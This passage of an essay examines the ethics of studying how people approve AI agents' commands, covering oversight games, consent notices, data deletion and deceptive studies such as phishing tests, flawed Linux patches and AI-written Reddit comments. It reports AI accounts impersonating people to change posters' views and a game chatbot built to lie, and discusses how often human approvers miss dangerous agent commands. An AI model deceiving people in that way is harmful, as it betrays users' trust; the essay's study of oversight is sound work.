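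Kaushik and colleagues propose changing the Common Rule so that it treats releasing such data the same as analysing them. They also want review boards to consider a series of related studies together, in case one team splits its work in two. Both ideas are sensible, but neither would affect a company or hobbyist whom the rule does not bind. The second also requires researchers to predict which questions they will want to ask, and in machine learning they often decide after they have the data.

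Removing names may not make old records safe, either. Kaushik and colleagues describe a team that used published datasets with anonymous worker codes to train models to predict which worker had written a text. The Congressional Research Service reports similar worries that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous information. A transcript of somebody questioning a chatbot could reveal more than a list of yes-or-no answers, which reveals little.

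Kaushik and colleagues look to employment law and workplace rules to protect crowdworkers who are not human subjects. People who play a free game have no employer, so if its maker uses their answers only to train a model, they may have neither workplace protections nor those given to research subjects.

### A hobbyist, a university and a company

The table applies these tests to two oversight games and an investment game from the AI company DeepMind. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) gave groups of four players coins to keep or put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. An AI system designed some of the rules. Players could earn real money and voted on which rule they preferred. A company could study approval decisions in an oversight game in much the same way.

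| Test | "Continue? Y/N" | RogueAI | DeepMind's investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Hobbyist | University group | Company, with academic co-authors |
| Research, as the Common Rule defines it | Probably, once Wauters began studying how people decide | Yes | Yes |
| Players are human subjects by that definition | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Common Rule binds the maker | No, without US federal involvement | No, without US federal involvement | No, without US federal involvement |
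| Data protection law | Depends on what the server stores | Depends partly on what players typed | Probably applies, because the company had to pay people |

In all three cases, the players may meet the American definition of human subjects, but the maker's obligations come from sources other than the American rule.

For the Trieste group, the rules would come from Italian and EU law and the university's own policies. Candussio and colleagues acknowledge only European funding, so there is no sign that the Common Rule applied. They designed the game to record no personally identifiable information, but players could type anything, including their own names, and the game sent their questions to OpenAI's model. If a message contained personal data, the university would also be responsible for what happened to that data at OpenAI.

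DeepMind's game shows why a company might want a review even if the law doesn't require one, because it was plainly research about people, regardless of who paid for it. Koster and colleagues studied how people shared money and used earlier players' decisions to train neural networks to imitate those players. In one set of comparisons, 2,508 people played and voted.

DeepMind has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee to review its studies with people. Facebook announced its own review panel for research in October 2014, after the dispute over the News Feed. Such committees can catch problems that a product team would overlook, and unlike a hobbyist, a large company can easily afford one. But the company usually decides which projects they see and what happens if they object.

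The Common Rule offers a useful standard for judging a company's internal review. It requires a review board to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution, and it bars anyone with a conflicting interest in a project from reviewing it. A company could adopt these requirements voluntarily. The rule on conflicting interests would matter most for an oversight game, since a company that sells an automated check benefits if human approvers look careless. A company could also hire an outside board. A commenter on Retraction Watch who had worked for one pointed out that Facebook could have done so.

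### Whether a hobbyist owes less

The case for holding hobbyists to a looser standard is quite strong. The Common Rule grew out of serious abuses, above all the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Those researchers had public money, medical authority and their patients' trust, all of which a hobbyist who makes a browser game lacks. The player risks losing a minute and getting a bad score, and can close the page at any time.

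Formal review could also end most such games. A university researcher can use the university's review board, but a hobbyist has to find a private one and probably pay it. If every hobbyist had to do that, more of the evidence on human oversight would come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Wauters had no automated check to sell, which is a good reason to want games like "Continue? Y/N" to exist. Newspapers also publish the results of readers' quizzes, and nobody expects them to consult an ethics committee first.

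The counterargument is that the player's position doesn't depend on who made the game. If a university copied "Continue? Y/N" exactly and put it on its own website, players would see the same commands, make the same mistakes, contribute to the same kind of statistic and have the same reasons to want to know about it. In discussing loopholes, Kaushik and colleagues similarly argue that people in similar situations deserve the same oversight, however researchers divide up the work. Players may not even know what kind of maker they are dealing with, since a link on Hacker News doesn't show who funded the game.

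A hobbyist's game may be riskier for players than a university's in one respect. A university usually has rules on storing data and somebody to complain to. A hobbyist may have neither, and may keep the server logs for years without thinking about them.

Each argument is right about a different duty. Board review is burdensome and guards mainly against risks that a one-minute anonymous game hardly creates, so it is reasonable to excuse a hobbyist from it. Telling players that their answers will be used to study how people make decisions takes almost no effort, so even a maker with no institution should do it.

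## What consent would require in a game

Informed consent requires that players be told about the research, understand it, agree without pressure and be able to change their minds later. Someone who clicks a link to play for a minute can easily refuse, but may not understand much of what they agree to.

Players can easily refuse because they can close the page at any point and lose little, whereas someone who leaves a paid study may lose the payment. But if leaving is the only way to refuse, staying may show only that the person wanted to play, not that they chose to contribute to a study.

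Players of "Continue? Y/N" would need to know that someone is studying how they approve commands, what the game records, who will see those records and how to get them deleted. This information can be brief, but making sure that anyone reads it is much harder. Studies that have to hide their purpose are a separate problem.

### Who reads the form

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, had 543 people sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" option let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. Although 93% agreed to the terms, 98% missed the clauses about sharing data with employers and the US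 National Security Agency, and about handing over a first-born child as payment.

Research consent forms are usually much shorter, but people don't read those carefully either. Douglas, McGorray and Ewell (2021), in *Some researchers wear yellow pants, but even fewer participants read consent forms*, put the first half of that title in consent forms for in-person experiments and later tested whether people remembered the colour. Most participants in the first study had not read the form thoroughly. In the second, people were more likely to have read the opening sections on procedure and risks than the later ones on benefits and confidentiality. Even when the phrase was near the beginning, fewer than 70% remembered the colour. Some may have read the phrase and forgotten it, though such an odd phrase is probably easy to remember. In the third study, people remembered less if the researcher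 left the room while they read.

A web game has no researcher present to check whether players have read the consent form. *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* covers seven studies with 7,378 people and estimates that 6% to 8.9% could plausibly have read the form, while another 17.8% could have skimmed it. *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate* reports a main study in which some forms said that the researchers would share the data openly. Of the people whose form included this statement, 36.7% recalled it, but so did 34% of those whose form did not. In a follow-up with 38 people, participants spent an average of 26 seconds on a form of about 500 words, which takes about two minutes to read at a normal speed.

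A click on "I agree" is therefore very weak evidence that someone understood the terms. Asking for the click does give the few people who read them a chance to refuse, and they may well use it. The people who declined NameDrop's terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. Reading the terms may have put them off, or wary people may read more. Either way, a game's maker can't assume that the people who didn't read the terms would have agreed if they had.

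These results suggest mentioning the research in the first line of a game's notice, keeping the notice very short and repeating the main points after play. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms, which is another reason to keep the notice short. But a notice of two or three sentences shown before a game would need to be tested separately.

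### How other games ask

Bleeding Edge is a team fighting game that came out for the Xbox in 2020. Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, used records of more than 100,000 games to study, among other things, when players fight or run away. Players had agreed to a licence in a pop-up when they first logged in, and Microsoft's review board approved the data collection. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, add that the game recorded matches partly so that players could rewatch them and partly for research. These researchers removed players' Xbox IDs and worked under a data-sharing agreement with the game's studio.

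The NameDrop results suggest that few players read that licence, and neither paper quotes its wording on research. So the players' protection came mostly from the board and the removal of IDs. A hobbyist who copied only the pop-up would leave out both of these stronger protections.

Radboud University's Mafia study gives participants much more information. In *Human and LLM Reasoning in Team Games*, Kempinski shows people situations from Mafia, a party game in which secret killers hide among the players, and asks what they would do. The consent page gives an ethics approval number, the time required, what happens to the data and three contact addresses, one of them for concerns that people would rather not raise with the researcher. It is about 210 words long and takes around 50 seconds to read. That is reasonable before a study of 10 to 15 minutes, but reading it would take almost as long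 as playing a run of "Continue? Y/N".

The survey of coding-agent users took even longer, 20 to 30 minutes. It had ethics approval and required consent. Wu and colleagues admitted only adults. People they reached through social media and referrals had to give an email address only if they wanted the US$6 gift card.

Researchers have asked players for consent even when their studies were exempt from full ethics review. Carnegie Mellon's review board exempted the study of human players in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* as a benign behavioural intervention, but the researchers still obtained informed consent from all participants. The study in *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* was also exempt. Its participants, students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, received the terms and the rules together when they joined the study's chat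 channel, and confirmed their consent before playing.

An oversight game could borrow from Borderlands 3, a commercial shooting game with an optional scientific puzzle inside it. According to *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game*, players saw a video about how and why researchers would use the data just before data collection began. Anyone who disliked this could skip the puzzle and carry on with the rest of the game. Those players were helping to work out how microbes are related, whereas an oversight game also has to explain that the players themselves are the subject of the research.

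In GrindInc (2026), a university research game, people chat, vote and rate messages for imaginary money. Its notice clearly states that the game collects data for training and evaluating AI, and it bars anyone under 16. But it treats playing as agreement, so people who object to the data collection can't play.

### What the two oversight games disclose

The launch post on scalex.dev invites readers to play but includes no notice about data, and the results post does not mention consent, privacy or ethics review. The game's own pages may contain a notice, so players may still have been informed.

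Candussio and colleagues likewise don't mention consent, parental permission or ethics review in their account of RogueAI. They may have obtained all three. The students and professors who ran the stand may have explained the research to visitors in person, which might work better than leaving them alone with a form. Readers can't tell whether any of this happened, but a couple of sentences in the paper would have made it clear.

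"Continue? Y/N" also shows how a notice can go out of date. Wauters added the score distributions after a player in the Wirbelwind thread suggested it. That player presumably didn't mind the game keeping scores, but couldn't consent for other players. Later players who saw how they ranked could infer that the game stored results, but not that Wauters would publish findings from them.

A maker can save the version of the notice with each run and use the run only for purposes that version covered. In Wauters's case, this might have excluded the earliest recorded runs.

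### Children, colleagues and pasted scores

RogueAI's festival players were of different ages, and the paper does not report how many were children. A child can understand that one of the chatbots may lie without understanding what it means for a university to keep the conversation. At a festival, a parent is often nearby and can decide about the data, but a child using a website can claim to be older.

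The shared computer makes this harder, because one parent's agreement doesn't cover the next child who plays. The game would have to show its notice again after every session. Letting children play and keeping none of their data would be simpler. This would remove an unknown number of RogueAI's 415 completed sessions, but a result for adults would be more relevant to oversight at work.

Adults can come under pressure too. One player on Hacker News was sharing "Continue? Y/N" with coworkers, and another thought it could be useful for training. If a manager sends round the link and asks for scores, a developer can't easily refuse to play or keep a bad result private. The title "Human Bottleneck", which is a joke on a forum, could then count against the developer in a performance review.

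Judging anyone on one run would also be unfair, because a player who catches two-thirds of threats on average will miss at least two out of three threats about a quarter of the time. A maker who wants companies to use a game should give managers only the average for a large team, and tell the team so before anyone plays.

Some players give up their anonymity. One pasted the game's summary into the thread under a username, showing a score of 2,343 and eight out of eight threats caught. The player chose to publish that summary, but if Wauters released every run with its exact score and date, anyone could look for the matching run and might find every safe command the player had refused. Rounding the scores and leaving out the dates would make this much harder. Wauters's posts give only totals and averages for all players, which do not carry this risk.

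### Deleting a run

The right to withdraw is hard to combine with anonymity, because a maker who can't tell which run belongs to which participant can't delete the right one. Kempinski assures participants that nobody can trace their answers back to them and also invites them to withdraw by email. The page honestly warns that already anonymous data may be impossible to delete, so the offer may be of little use.

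GrindInc stores a nickname that players can email to the project to have their contributions deleted. The project promises to remove them from its database and from future datasets. Deletion doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

For a one-minute game, a "delete my run" button on the final screen would be enough for most people and wouldn't require a name. A random code could let players delete their run for another month, after which the maker would erase the codes. Until then the records would be a little less anonymous, but that seems reasonable if it gives players a month to reconsider.

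Few people may use either option. Wu and colleagues removed nine submissions for various reasons, including withdrawal, so at most nine of 583 people withdrew. But those respondents wanted to be paid, and people with an embarrassing score and no money at stake might withdraw more often.

Deleting a run need not mean recalculating published averages, since removing one run from 40,000 changes an average by less than 0.003 percentage points. The problem is more serious if the maker has released individual runs or used them to train a model, because neither is easy to undo.

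### Using the answers for something else

Jelley and colleagues trained an AI agent to imitate Bleeding Edge players, using 9,875 hours of individual play from 2020 to 2022. A player who is happy for researchers to study how people play may also be happy for a machine to copy them, but these are separate questions.

The difference matters more in an oversight game. RogueAI's transcripts could help train a system that detects lies, but they also show which lies people believed, so they could help train one that lies better. Approvals and denials from "Continue? Y/N" could improve an automated permission check or help a company advertise one. A developer might be happy to contribute to public research on permission prompts but object to helping a company sell a replacement for them. One player in the Wirbelwind thread found the game interesting "as an ad for the company", but didn't say which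 company.

A game's maker can rule out such uses in advance. Google's *Privacy Notice* (2025) for its game AI Quests limits the company to anonymous totals, which it uses only to improve the game and never sells. The promise is clear, but an oversight game that made it could not publish its findings.

Anthropic sampled real Claude Code sessions only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. This is much better than relying on a clause in the terms of service, because an opt-in is a choice specifically about data. But the choice is still very general, and a user who opted in to help improve the model could hardly have foreseen that Anthropic would grade sessions for harm and use the results to justify changing the product's default setting.

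Asking users for consent again before every analysis would be impractical and would probably shrink the sample greatly. Anthropic could instead publish a list of completed analyses for the users who opted in, and offer training and analysis as separate choices if it doesn't already. A game's maker has only one study to explain to each new visitor, so it can be more specific from the start.

### A design for a one-minute game

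Before the first round, the player would see a notice like this one:

> This game is also a study of how people approve AI agents' commands. If you are 18 or over and agree, we will keep your answers, without your name, and publish average results. You can also play without taking part in the study.

The notice would have two buttons of the same size below it, "Play and take part" and "Just play". It is 40 words long and takes about ten seconds to read. A link could lead to the details, including who runs the game and how long they keep the data. RogueAI's version would also need a warning that players' questions go to OpenAI and a request not to type real names.

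If the game asked for consent, some people would leave and others would play without joining the study. Suppose that 10% of 40,000 would-be players left and 20% of the rest played without joining. The study would keep 28,800 runs, and the margin of error due to chance, already tiny, would grow by about 18%. Bias would be the bigger problem. If the people left out would have had a miss rate 10 percentage points lower than those in the study, the published miss rate would be 2.8 points higher than the rate for all 40,000. Bias in that direction is quite plausible, because people who read notices before clicking may also read commands before approving them.

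The notice should change behaviour only slightly, because players already know that the game is testing their judgement. In experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, weak hints in opposite directions produced a gap equivalent to about six points in the miss rate. This notice doesn't hint whether the maker expects players to do well or badly, so its effect is probably smaller.

People who choose "Just play" would get the same commands, but their browser would calculate the score and then discard the answers. Small games can do this. Watts and Wealth's *Privacy* describes one that saves progress on the player's device and leaves its analytics off by default. The browser could also compare the score with the published distribution, so that people who refuse still see how they rank. The maker would have to turn off the server's log of IP addresses or tell players about it.

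In the example above, this mode would remove 7,200 runs from the study, and the maker would learn nothing about how those people played. A count of those runs would at least show readers how much data was missing. The mode would also let people practise before a recorded run, which would lower the miss rate. Asking "Have you played before?" would identify most of those who had practised.

Further uses would need an opt-in after play, with separate unticked boxes for sharing individual answers with other researchers and for training AI. Players would see these boxes after the last command but before their score, because people who know they did badly may be less willing to share. Suppose half of the players missed 20% of threats and the other half missed 47.4%, an average of 33.7%. If 60% of the better half agreed to share but only 40% of the worse half did, the miss rate in the shared data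 would be about 31%. The headline figure would avoid this bias because players would have consented to that use before the game. The opt-in can't affect the run that has just ended, though some people would close the page without answering.

Finally, the player would get the score and a debriefing. *Data collection*, a textbook chapter on experiments, treats explaining the research afterwards as a duty. In the game, a few sentences would cover what the study measures, which commands were threats and why, and how to delete the run. The debriefing should also mention that threats are much rarer at work than in the game and that a single bad score means very little.

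The delete button would remove some of the worst runs from the data. Even if 2% of players used it and all of them had missed every threat, the average miss rate would fall only from 33.7% to about 32.3%. The maker could also report how many people had deleted their runs. The explanations would also give away the answers. The maker can exclude repeat runs but can't stop people from discussing the game with others who haven't played yet.

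## Testing approvers without telling them

Even players who skip the notice know to expect dangerous commands in a game about them. People in an unannounced test don't know that anyone is measuring their decisions, so they have no reason to be more careful than usual, but they also can't give informed consent.

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz's *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* describes this conflict in research on phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords and other secrets. The paper calls for experiments to be both ethical and accurate, which it describes as "requirements of contradictory forces". An ethical experiment exposes participants to no risk, and an accurate one estimates the success rate of real attacks rather than only setting an upper or lower limit on it. A game that warns its players fails the second requirement because, even if nothing else distorted its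 results, the warning would make its miss rate only a lower limit on the rate at work.

### From full disclosure to none

Researchers can tell people everything, nothing, or something in between.

| Level | What people know beforehand | Example with permission prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | What the researchers measure, and how | "Some of the next 20 prompts are fake threats. We will count how many you approve." |
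| Advance agreement to be misled | That the researchers will hide or falsify something | "We can't explain everything until afterwards. Do you still want to take part?" |
| Partial disclosure | That they are in a study, but not what it measures | "This is a coding study." |
| No disclosure | Nothing | An ordinary working day with a fake prompt in it |

Advance agreement can hide the same fact as partial disclosure, but people asked to agree in advance know that something is being withheld and can refuse for that reason. They may also start looking for it, which makes the test a little less realistic. In a coding study, though, they could just as easily suspect that the secret concerns their typing speed or code quality. Asking for advance agreement therefore seems to improve on partial disclosure with little loss of realism.

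The paid testers in Anthropic's study knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also misled them by showing a command in the prompt that the agent had not asked to run, although nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Anthropic calls this "standard blind-study design". In a blind drug trial, however, patients normally know that they might get a placebo and agree not to find out until later. Anthropic doesn't say whether the testers agreed to anything similar, and it doesn't mention an ethics review or a debriefing, though all of these may have happened.

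The omission matters because 910 testers approved a dangerous command, and the vendor that hired them recorded their answers. A professional tester might reasonably want to know whether that record will affect their next job.

### When ethics codes allow deception

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when each person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. People can then withdraw their data.

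These rules fit partial disclosure better than no disclosure. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* describes the work of the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who accept that some misinformation research has to disguise its purpose because suspicious participants behave differently. But they still want researchers to tell people at the outset that they are taking part in research, and to get explicit consent for using their data.

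Some rules allow tests with no disclosure. A review board can waive consent under the Common Rule, though researchers should give people the relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The psychologists' code also lets researchers study job or organisational effectiveness in a workplace without consent, if they don't expect to cause distress or harm. The study must pose no risk to anyone's employability, and the researchers must protect confidentiality. A company could plausibly use this provision to test its developers' approvals, but not if their managers would see who failed.

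### Phishing at Indiana University

In 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent fake emails to 921 students, without warning, to see who would enter their university password on an outside website. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues report in *Social Phishing* (2007) that 72% did so when the message seemed to come from a friend, compared with 16% when it seemed to come from a stranger. The researchers verified the passwords but did not store them.

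The university's review board gave the experiment a full committee review and waived consent because warning the students would have changed the result. Two graduate students ran the experiment for a course taught by Filippo Menczer, who admitted to the student newspaper that it was deceptive but said "there was no other way to conduct the study" (Indiana Daily Student's *Students go phishing for user info*, 2005).

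Afterwards, the researchers sent a debriefing email that linked to a blog for anonymous comments. Some students called for the university to fire, expel or prosecute the researchers. But the campus support centre received only 30 complaints, equal to 1.7% of the 1,731 people involved, and the researchers excluded the seven people who asked to be excluded. Most of the 440 blog posts were supportive, but they are weak evidence of what the students thought, because a technology website had covered the story and outsiders could post too. Some outsiders insulted the students who had complained, and the researchers closed the blog after three days.

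The 1,731 people included 810 whose names the researchers had used as senders. The experiment didn't test any decision these people made, yet some thought they had a virus and may have changed their passwords or installed antivirus software unnecessarily. The experiment also took place near the end of the semester, when students already had plenty to worry about. A board that considers only the people being tested would miss the harm to those whose names are used.

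No one on the blog admitted falling for the message, although many said they were speaking for friends who had. Jagatic and colleagues conclude that surveys probably underestimate how often phishing succeeds. People who weren't fooled may have been more willing to post. Still, if people won't admit a mistake even anonymously, researchers have good reason to measure behaviour directly rather than rely on surveys, including when they study how people approve commands.

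The paper was one of its journal's most downloaded of 2007, according to Indiana University's *Social Phishing* page. The university ran a campaign to warn students about phishing. The newspaper's editorial, *Students make easy bait* (2005), called the research vital but warned that students who feel victimised will be less willing to support research.

### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux maintainers do a job much like answering permission prompts. They accept or reject patches, which are changes people propose to the code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent them deliberately flawed patches to study whether such patches could be accepted. The maintainers did not know about the study.

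A leading security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, accepted the resulting paper. Its programme committee later investigated and found that the maintainers had rejected all three flawed patches, though not necessarily because of the flaws (IEEE S&P, 2021). Three rejections for unclear reasons provide almost no evidence about how often maintainers miss a flaw. The committee likewise concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

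No ethics board had reviewed the study beforehand. After people objected to the paper's abstract on Twitter that November, the conference asked the researchers to consult their university's board. The board decided that the work was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. In 2021, the IEEE S&P committee acknowledged that it had been a mistake to allow a review after the fact. It also found that the researchers had given the board too little detail and had not debriefed the maintainers.

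The larger reaction came in April 2021, when the same group sent five more patches. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021) describes these as honest but superfluous work that reviewers considered poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took them for another experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware, and banned the university from contributing. More than 80 developers then helped to check its past contributions (TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*). Reading three flawed patches takes little time in comparison. Most of the work arose because developers no longer knew which of the university's other patches to trust.

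Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper, writing that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy its methods. They had concluded that researchers should get community leaders' approval before such a study. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* are stricter, requiring researchers to fully disclose the study to the individual developers and get their explicit agreement. This is the better rule for approvals at work too, because a manager's permission doesn't show that the developers agreed.

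### AI-written comments on Reddit

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to comment on 1,061 of these posts and measured how often the comments changed the poster's mind. The forum bans AI-generated comments. Some of the accounts also pretended to be people with relevant experiences, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

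*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) justifies the experiment on the grounds that participants in earlier studies were paid and knew they were being observed, which could have biased the results. It also states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But according to the university's account in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and asked for a better justification, as much information for participants as possible and full compliance with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the platform's rules. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers.

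The researchers told the forum's moderators only after collecting the data. In April 2025 the moderators informed the members and filed a complaint. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. They had deceived people for four months to produce important evidence, but the public got only a preliminary summary.

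Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not debating bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Losing that trust would be a harm even if no comment upset anyone, and it would also affect members who never received one.

Telling each poster that a comment came from an AI would have spoiled the experiment, but the researchers could still have asked the moderators first. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and they could point to a list of earlier studies. They might well have refused this one, but one of the site's readers commented that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking. The same reader cited the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the details. For example, voters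 can agree to let the army keep its war plans secret, and members of a forum could vote on whether to allow deceptive research.

### Whether approvals at work justify it

The case for unannounced tests is that many people rely on approval prompts, and no other method measures well how often approvers miss threats in ordinary work. Players in a game know to expect threats, surveys depend on memory and honesty, and usage data don't show which commands were threats. If developers at work approve most of the dangerous commands they see, the prompts give their employers a false sense of security. A harmless fake prompt takes a few seconds of a developer's time, whereas a leaked key could do a company serious harm. Meyer's defence of A/B testing also applies here, since a company that never tests its prompts still exposes everyone to an unproven safeguard.

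I accept this as a case for testing at work, but it doesn't show that the tests have to be secret. The psychologists' code allows deception only when no effective honest alternative is feasible. The IEEE S&P committee thought a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative as the Linux study, with much less potential for harm.

Anthropic's test environment was such a simulation. Its main weakness is that testers had nothing of their own to lose. A secret test at work would fix this, but researchers could first improve the simulation by recruiting experienced developers, asking them to agree in advance to being given incomplete information, and reporting how many safe commands they refuse. Until someone has tried this, researchers will find it hard to justify a secret test as necessary.

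Secret tests could also make real prompts less useful. A prompt works only if developers believe it shows what the agent is about to do. If they learn that the tool's maker has been showing them fake commands, they have reason to doubt the rest. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a real threat and one in 1,000 is a test. Ten of every 11 dangerous-looking prompts would then be tests. A developer who knew this might correctly block a real attempt to steal a password, assume it was a test and never check what else the agent had done.

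Developers could also lose standing at work. Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command 86% of the time. If developers did nearly as badly, a company that kept individual results would soon have a failure on record for almost everyone. A manager could ignore most of these failures but cite one when looking for an excuse to refuse somebody a promotion. The company might also punish developers for mistakes caused by a badly designed prompt.

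Many employers send staff fake phishing emails. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader mentioned such tests at work and thought it absurd to treat the flawed Linux patches like medical experiments on people. Another replied that a senior person will have authorised a workplace test, and that employees have probably accepted terms allowing security monitoring. This explains why an employer has more authority to test its staff than a stranger does, but it doesn't mean the staff have agreed to research, since people rarely read such terms and can't easily refuse them. An employer that wants to publish the results should ask staff for separate consent.

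### Agreeing in advance to test prompts

A company could tell its developers that, over the next six months, their coding tool will occasionally display a fake dangerous command and record whether they approve it. Those who agreed would know everything except when the tests would appear and what they would look like. This arguably satisfies even the Linux rule on full disclosure. It is also much closer to ordinary work than a game is, because the developers would have their own projects and deadlines, and nearly all their prompts would be real.

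Airports already run similar tests. Threat image projection software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, and the screener then sees a message explaining that the weapon was not there. Screeners know about these tests and still have to do their jobs. But finding weapons is their whole job, so developers with other work to do may be less patient with such tests.

Suppose 100 developers each see 1,000 prompts a month, one of which is a test. Six months would produce 600 test decisions. If developers missed about half the tests, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, or perhaps six if some developers are consistently more careful than others. Even a six-point margin would be small enough to tell whether developers perform more like the game's players or like Anthropic's testers.

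Knowing about the tests would probably make people more careful, at least at first. To see whether this wears off, researchers could randomly assign half of the developers to get their first test in the first week and the other half in the third month. A higher miss rate in the later group would suggest that people had gone back to their usual habits. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 400 developers in each group, so only a large company or several smaller ones together could do it. Colleagues would also talk about the tests, which might remind the later group to be careful.

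The tool should reveal each test as soon as the developer answers. Otherwise, a developer who blocked a fake attack might spend the afternoon changing passwords unnecessarily. Immediate debriefing also lets developers know that a dangerous command was real if no follow-up message appears. Waiting six months would give cleaner data, because immediate debriefing would teach people what the tests look like. The main miss rate should therefore include only each developer's first test, which is another reason to recruit more than 100 people.

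A test prompt should be an extra prompt that isn't attached to any real command. Anthropic swapped the text of real prompts in its test environment. If a company did that on a live project, a developer who correctly refused the fake command could block a real one that the agent needed.

The hardest part is making the agreement voluntary. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to an employer's use of their data, because refusing may have consequences. An employer in the EU would therefore usually need another legal basis for handling the data, even if it also asked people whether they wanted to take part. It would help if outside researchers handled the sign-up and kept the individual results, so that managers never learned who had refused or failed. The employer could receive only the group's average, and developers could leave at any time.

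Some developers would still refuse, and they might be the ones who approve everything. If 70 of 100 developers joined and missed 60% of threats, while the other 30 would have missed 80%, the study would report a miss rate of 60% when the rate for the whole company was 66%. That error is tolerable for a company deciding whether to rely on its prompts. The researchers can publish the number of refusals so readers can judge how large the error might be.
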